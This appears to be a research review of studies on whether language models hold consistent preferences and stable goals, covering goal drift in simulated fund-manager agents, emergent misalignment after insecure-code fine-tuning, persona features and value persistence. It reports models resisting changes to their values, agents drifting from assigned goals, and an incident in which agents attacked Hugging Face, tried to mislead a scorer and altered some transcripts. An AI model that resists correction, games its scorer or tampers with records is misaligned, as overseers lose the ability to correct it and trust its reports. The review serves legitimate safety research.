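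The benefit of reasoning is also less certain than it appears from the pass rates. GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with reasoning, which made clear trends rarer in all six models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the fewest clear trends. Reasoning may therefore raise pass rates partly by leading models to give the same answer at every step of the ladder.

Without reasoning, the models passed 68 per cent of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 38 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. If so, a model's answers might come from several conflicting rankings.

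### One noisy ranking or several

In the town example, the model chose the library over the playground 67 per cent of the time, and the playground over the car park equally often. If these answers come from a single ranking, with independent noise of the same kind for every outcome, the model must choose the library over the car park at least 67 per cent of the time. The gap between those two is larger than either of the other gaps, so noise should reverse the choice less often. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity:

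p<sub>ik</sub> ≥ max(p<sub>ij</sub>, p<sub>jk</sub>) whenever p<sub>ij</sub> and p<sub>jk</sub> are both at least ½

Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of choosing i over j. A result of 80 per cent meets the requirement. A result of 55 per cent violates it by 12 points, even though the library is still chosen more often than not. A result of 40 per cent violates it by 27 points and makes the preferences circular.

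A mixture of rankings can violate the requirement even if each ranking is consistent. The three company directors ranked their plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY. If a model answered each question by following one director's ranking, picked at random, it would choose X over Y two thirds of the time and Y over Z two thirds of the time, but X over Z only one third of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations of transitivity in seven models. They asked the models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has a longer half-life. Each question had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and in both orders. In nearly every combination of model and question, the violations were larger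 than a single noisy ranking would produce. The models remained significantly intransitive even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every outcome. Suppose a model's score for the library is always close to 10.1 and its score for the playground is always close to 10.0, while its score for the car park averages 9.9 but varies widely. The model will usually choose the library over the playground, but it will choose either of them over the car park only slightly more than half the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has a single ranking. But bell-shaped noise of this kind cannot produce a circle,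 so it does not explain GPT-OSS-20B's choices.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, allowing for some random answers. In most cases, the mixtures predicted choices in pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. On the runaway-car question, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But mixtures do not explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 3 12B had only one effective ranking on three of the four questions, although its answers were also too inconsistent for a single ranking with equal noise.

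Multiple rankings also appear in models' answers to factual questions, so they do not necessarily reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. This looks like confusion about Denver, and similar confusion could affect answers about moral dilemmas.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of acts, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. They used six groups of descriptions, from most to least severe, and presented each group in two orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "1" or "2" as the first token of its answer, rather than repeating the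 questions.

| Explanation of the choices | What it requires | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The higher-ranked option has a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, applied decisively | The higher-ranked option has a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

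If a model made all its choices at random, about one set in 416 would fit a single ranking, so 36 out of 60 is much better than chance. The mixture test is hard to pass because it allows no other source of variation. If a model always chooses x over y and always chooses y over z, every ranking in the mixture must put x above z. If the model then chooses x over z only half the time, no mixture fits. Chawla and colleagues allowed random answers in their mixtures and judged the mixtures by how well they predicted new choices, which partly explains why the two studies disagree.

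### The order of the options

When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two descriptions, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

The order of the options can produce a perfectly consistent ranking by itself. If a model always picks the first option and the tester lists each pair alphabetically, apples will beat bananas, bananas will beat cherries and apples will beat cherries. Swapping the options within each pair will reverse the ranking. Transitive choices are therefore weak evidence of a preference when each pair is shown in only one order.

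Testers often average over orders and wordings to remove such effects, but averaging can create a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any ranking from the separate sets. An average may describe a model's tendency over many prompts but can be a poor guide to its answer to one of them.

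Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the order of the options strongly affected models' financial choices. They gave twelve models the expected return and standard deviation of two assets and required them to choose A or B with a single token. When the two assets were identical, nine models gave one label more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. But once the researchers had averaged over both orders, the models rarely showed circular preferences, in which they favoured one asset over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Among the sets of three assets that could reveal such a circle, the share of consistent ones ranged from 85.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100 per cent for four models.

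The strength of the preferences was less stable than their direction. When Buchanan and Foster added a third asset worse than the other two, the odds between the original two often changed. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score on this test, equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Fitted utilities depend on these odds, so if an irrelevant option raised the playground's share against the car park from 67 to 90 per cent, the gap between their utilities would grow from 0.69 to 2.2, although their ranking would stay the same.

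### Immediate and reasoned answers

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function that measures each model's attitude to risk:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. An asset with an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 is worth about 5.6 if β is 0.003 and 4.5 if β is 0.011. For an asset with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, the values are about 8.9 and 0.5, so a model with the lower β would choose the second asset and a model with the higher β would choose the first. The fitted values for the twelve models ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011, so all of them were averse to risk, but they would not all choose the same asset.

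To check that they could recover a known preference, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and another as if it were 0.0045. From the models' choices between new pairs of assets, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. A fitted utility function can therefore describe a model's choices very accurately, at least in this narrow setting. The result also suggests that a model's original attitude to risk is not very stable under modification, since training easily replaced it with a different one.

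These models answered without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they reasoned. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment, so it was close to risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster found that larger Qwen3 models were risk-averse when they answered immediately. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that reasoning may change which utility function fits a model's choices as well as how closely it fits them.

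Reasoning can also make a goal explicit. Tak and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes that it should maximize its profit and then compares expected values. If the model uses that sentence when it chooses, its goal for that answer is explicitly represented in the text. The model's consistency would then be poor evidence that it had an implicit goal before it started to reason.

The wording of the prompt can override such a goal. When Tak and colleagues told the reasoning model to simulate mild fear, it never chose the gamble. A utility function fitted to its choices under the neutral prompt would not have predicted this.

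### Whether preferred outcomes affect a model's work

All these experiments measure stated choices. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether their seven models also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

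The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first of the two prompts, excluding ties.

| First prompt compared with second | First text preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome compared with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort compared with no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
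| Harmful outcome compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort improved the texts in 25 of them, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. Length may explain some of that improvement, because the plea made the essays, abstracts and reports longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

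Zhou and Ackerman report that the models wrote no better with a prize than without one. This is evidence against the explanation that the models did their best in either case because they wanted both outcomes, even though three of the four types of outcome involved saving lives. The models may instead have treated the prizes as fictional. The harmful outcomes did affect their work, although this could be a trained reaction to harmful requests. Equally good work also doesn't rule out preferences, since a conscientious translator may prefer some clients and still work equally well for all of them.

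These utilities did not act as incentives for writing well in the experiment, but they might affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities may best predict behaviour that resembles the choices used to fit them.

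### A model's estimates of somebody else's preferences

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked the models to estimate that person's preferences in dollars.

Suppose flight A costs 300 dollars and flight B costs 350. A researcher asks a model about each flight separately, and it estimates that a traveller would pay up to 400 dollars for A and 480 for B. The traveller would then gain 100 dollars' worth from A and 130 from B, which makes B the better deal by 30 dollars. But when the researcher asks how much B's price would have to change to make the offers equally good, the model answers that B would have to be 20 dollars cheaper, which implies that A is the better deal.

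Ford and colleagues asked language models 300 questions 15 times each, using nine descriptions of people's preferences. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one dollar value per item could explain the average answers for all nine descriptions. The hypothesis failed on every description for five models and on four descriptions for Qwen 3.6 27B. With the best-fitting values, the remaining error averaged 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking led to clear preferences for opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons.

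The study included no human answers, and people may be inconsistent about such questions too. The results also do not show that the models' own goals are inconsistent. A shopping assistant that books flight B on Monday and flight A on Tuesday for the same traveller may have had the same goal on both days, to please him, but relied on different estimates of what he wanted.

### What a good fit leaves open

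A researcher could fit scores in the same way to a model's answers about which of two cities has more people. Gemma 4 31B's answers to that question have one effective ranking in Chawla and colleagues' analysis, but this is not evidence that the model wants some cities more than others. A good fit shows that a model orders the options consistently when it answers a certain question, but not whether it tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The model might, for example, be predicting which outcome most people would choose.

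As with the two maze programs, choices alone cannot show whether a goal is stored. A ranking fitted to a model's choices covers only the outcomes on the list, so a model that ranks a clean river highly may do so because it favours healthy fish, safe swimming or whatever sounds environmentally responsible.

The best evidence for an implicit goal would be a utility function that fits a model's choices when the options are presented in either order and the question is worded in several ways. The function would also have to predict the model's choices about improved versions of the outcomes, and how the model acts when it can bring those outcomes about. None of these studies tested a single model in all these ways, and none followed a model's preferences through a long task.

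## Tests of whether language models' goals last

Researchers have tested how long language models keep goals written in their prompts and, mostly in separate experiments, how long they keep tendencies from training, such as caution about security. The written goal is usually in the system prompt, text that the developer places before everything else the model reads and that stays unchanged while the agent works.

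### A written goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximize profit. Each step represented a quarter of a year, and in each one the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Each stock suited one goal or the other.

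In one test, the agent spent 30 quarters reading messages that favoured the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were earning more, or get an email arguing that it could help pension funds by pursuing profit. No message directly told it to change its goal. If it began to change anyway, it read articles that praised its new strategy.

To measure drift, the researchers ran the agent with and without pressure and compared the shares of available money it put into the right stocks. If it invested 80 per cent in low-emission stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum drift is 1. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

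All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further from the profit goal than the two weaker ones did. The researchers could not tell whether the models had a stronger preference for the emissions goal or the messages about emissions were more persuasive.

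Drift fell sharply when the prompt included instructions that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should completely ignore the other goal. Both prompts included the assigned goal, so storing it doesn't explain the difference. Some of the drift under the shorter prompt may have been reasonable, since a human fund manager who received many emails from unhappy investors might conclude that they no longer wanted what they had first asked for.

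In another test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The test used the stronger wording throughout. The agent had ten quarters to make the change. It could fail by buying the wrong stocks or by keeping the high-emission stocks it already owned, and the researchers scored these failures separately.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never showed drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took up more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any messages encouraging it to drift. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer.

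At the end of some runs, the researchers also asked the agents what their goal was. GPT-4o mini usually gave an answer close to the competing goal, although the original instruction was still in the text it had read. Sonnet never gave such an answer.

### Why the agents drifted

The instruction's distance back in the text does not alone explain the original drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case.

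They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings. An agent that copied the pattern of its past replies would keep writing nonsense. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and models that had drifted more in the original test tended to drift more in this one. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive evidence that agents drift by matching patterns in their earlier behaviour.

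This result is also harder to interpret because an agent that writes nonsense buys nothing, and so gets a high drift score without pursuing profit. The experiment suggests that a record of past behaviour can stop an agent from following a written goal, but not that the record gives it another goal.

In a third experiment, models continued records that other models had started. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record, and Sonnet's purchases showed drift for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant. Later researchers made this kind of handover their main test.

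### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models. They scored the portfolio in each quarter, so an agent that corrected its mistakes could return to zero:

drift = ½ − ½ × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with 70 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of ½ − ½ × 0.4 = 0.3.

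In the basic test, the agents had to maximize profit for 30 quarters while messages urged them to consider the environment. In the handover test, each newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and managed the fund for ten more. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximize profit. In a further test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters without announcing it.

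| Model | 30 quarters under pressure | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
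| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | Almost no drift | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Almost no drift | Did not reliably return to the goal | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Continued to drift | Kept the old goal |

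The handover results varied considerably between runs of the same model. In a harder version, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters pursuing a temporary goal and another ten failing to abandon it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others generally spent new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

Some of the measured drift may come from models misunderstanding unclear instructions rather than from weak goals. When the prompt did not say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini could not fully return to the goal after a handover. When the prompt included that requirement, it did so consistently.

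The results in the last column are the most relevant to unstored goals. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude without reasoning kept maximizing profit after the instruction to do so had disappeared. The profit goal may still have been stored, since the agent's own earlier messages remained and may have mentioned it. But the old goal continued without its official statement, and officially stating the new goal was not enough to make it take over.

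In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's tendency to put the system prompt ahead of other instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would keep its goal. They measured this tendency by having a user ask for the opposite of what the system prompt required. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it drifted badly after handovers. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had adopted new system prompts without difficulty.

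The effect of a handover also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had a system prompt instruction to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on them to favour the sickest. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had yielded to this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio, but they did not test this explanation, and they ran only five simulations of each kind.

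### Written instructions against trained values

A written goal may be harder to keep when it conflicts with what training has taught the model. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in random order, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, the instruction might tell the agent to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for the check. In other runs, the instruction favoured the check and the comments argued for skipping it.

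GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to save time at first, but by the ninth request it violated that instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted far less. When the instruction was to keep personal data in full and the comments argued for privacy, it went from no violations to almost constant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted more readily toward privacy than away from it, and more readily from convenience to security than the reverse, but it rarely gave up speed for security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy instead.

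Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others. This is plausible, because both instructions were equally explicit and only one lasted. But the comments for security and those for speed were different texts, so one set may have been more persuasive. The study covered three pairs of values, all related to safety, and did little to isolate causes.

The comments also included arguments for security, so the agent did not have to rely only on an unwritten value. But the prompt contained no reason to give a comment more weight than the instruction. If Saebo and colleagues are right, that reason came from training.

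### Narrow training with broad effects

None of these experiments changed the model's weights. Researchers have to train the model again to test whether a trained tendency is stable under modification. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no explanation.

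The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. These made up 20 per cent of its answers, compared with none before. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

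Similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model also learns from the intention the answers seem to imply. Someone who secretly leaves a security hole in a customer's program, unlike a teacher demonstrating one, probably means harm.

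Later studies differ on how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, mainly the largest. It appeared late in training, and stopping earlier often avoided it. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping because misalignment and coding performance were closely linked in the model they followed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four families it tested, including two large Qwen models.

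These results show that a trained tendency to avoid harm can weaken when developers train a model on something else, but they don't show that a new goal has replaced it. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and most of GPT-4o's answers remained harmless. A model with the goal of harming people would presumably choose its harmful answers more carefully.

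### A feature that controls the change

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause of the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training, then found the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment.

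The most effective of these seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Changing a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misaligned answers.

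The features may exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant structure before anyone had produced a misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that learning the broad change is measurably more stable and efficient than learning only the narrow task. If a model already represents villains, training may more easily make it act like one in general than teach it a special rule for code.

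The persona features pass one part of the test for goal realism, because changing a single feature affects behaviour in many unrelated situations. The experiments did not test whether the network then pursues a new goal skilfully. A persona also differs from a goal. An actor playing a villain may threaten everyone on stage without trying to achieve anything, and a feature could likewise make a model talk like a villain without representing any outcome for the model to pursue.

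### Whether more training removes the change

Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The misalignment was therefore easy to reverse, at least on the questions they asked.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the prompt resembled the coding data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. The tendency had survived the corrective training in a small range of situations, and a test of stability under modification will miss it unless the test also varies the situation.

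### Values from earlier training

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how well good tendencies also survive further training. It compared models trained on different accounts of AI during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. All of the models then received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the models trained on positive accounts of AI were still more aligned than the baseline models.

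*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models kept their trained values after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples. Their scores on values fell regardless of how developers had instilled the values, but models that had been trained on them from the start of pretraining still scored highest. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the loss.

Early training gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak stayed at about 2 per cent with the safety examples but rose to between 20 and 60 per cent without them, depending on the model. The same chemistry training could therefore leave a model with much of its advantage in values while destroying much of its resistance to jailbreaks.

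Related work suggests that how long a behaviour lasts depends on when the model learned it and what the model is trained on afterwards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites evidence that ten examples designed to do damage can compromise a model's safety training, and that ordinary code did less damage than two other common kinds of training data.

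The pretraining studies show that early influences remain detectable after later training. This is weaker evidence of stability than an unchanged goal would be, because a model can lose much of an early influence and still keep an advantage over a comparison model. The models might also act differently in a situation where only a strong commitment would hold.

Arike and colleagues also cite evidence from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to. We would expect this behavior from the arguments for goal preservation.

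### Inferring a motive from an incident

Outside experiments, investigators may have to infer a goal from the records an agent leaves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main goal of the roughly 700 agents involved seemed to be understanding the program that would score their work, and that stealing the answers seemed less important.

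No person had given the agents this aim. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, inferred it from what they did, what they wrote to one another and how they reasoned. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a genuine solution would have been of little use to them. They also tried several ways of misleading the scorer, which suggests that they had a goal rather than a habit.

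Other goals could explain much of the same evidence. The agents may have tried to understand the scorer in order to pass their own tests, although that does not explain why some ran experiments that risked their own scores to help the group. METR also noticed that agents were generally inclined to help other agents, who sometimes assigned tasks. An agent that joined the attack may have wanted to understand the scorer, to help its peers or just to do what they asked.

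Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had made minor changes to about 7 per cent of them. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

The investigators could not query the main model, so they couldn't vary the circumstances, for instance by giving an agent a full description of the scorer and seeing whether it still joined in. Their investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Their inference is a reasonable account of several days' activity, but it doesn't establish that the model would pursue the same aim in other settings or after retraining.

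### Whether storage makes a goal last

The designed tests measure different kinds of stability, so their scores can't show directly whether written or trained goals last longer.

| Test | Where the goal or tendency comes from | Stability measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trading under pressure | System prompt | During a run |
| Taking over from a drifted agent | System prompt | During a run, in a situation another agent created |
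| Changing the goal in the system prompt | Old prompt and the agent's record | Under modification of the prompt |
| Coding against trained values | System prompt and training | During a run |
| Training on insecure code | Earlier training | Under modification of the weights |
| Coding prompts after corrective training | Training on insecure code | Under modification and across situations |
| Training on chemistry | Earlier training | Under modification of the weights |

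In the trading tests, the instruction stayed the same while the behaviour changed, so storing a goal is not enough to make it last. A written goal works only as long as the agent keeps consulting it and giving it enough weight. That depends on the agent's tendency to follow instructions, which may itself not be explicitly stored. The newer models resisted pressure better with much the same kind of instruction, so the improvement probably came from their training.

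A tendency can also last without being written down. Effects of pretraining survived millions of later examples, and misalignment triggered by coding prompts survived 10,000 corrective examples. However, a tendency that isn't written in the prompt may still be stored, because the persona features show that weights can produce internal structures that control a broad tendency. These studies also haven't shown that such tendencies are goals.

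A more direct comparison would be to give one copy of a model a goal in its prompt and train another copy to pursue the same goal without being told what it is. After checking that both copies pursued the goal equally well, researchers could expose them to the same pressure, handovers and retraining. They would also need to look inside the trained copy, since it might have learned to store the goal explicitly.
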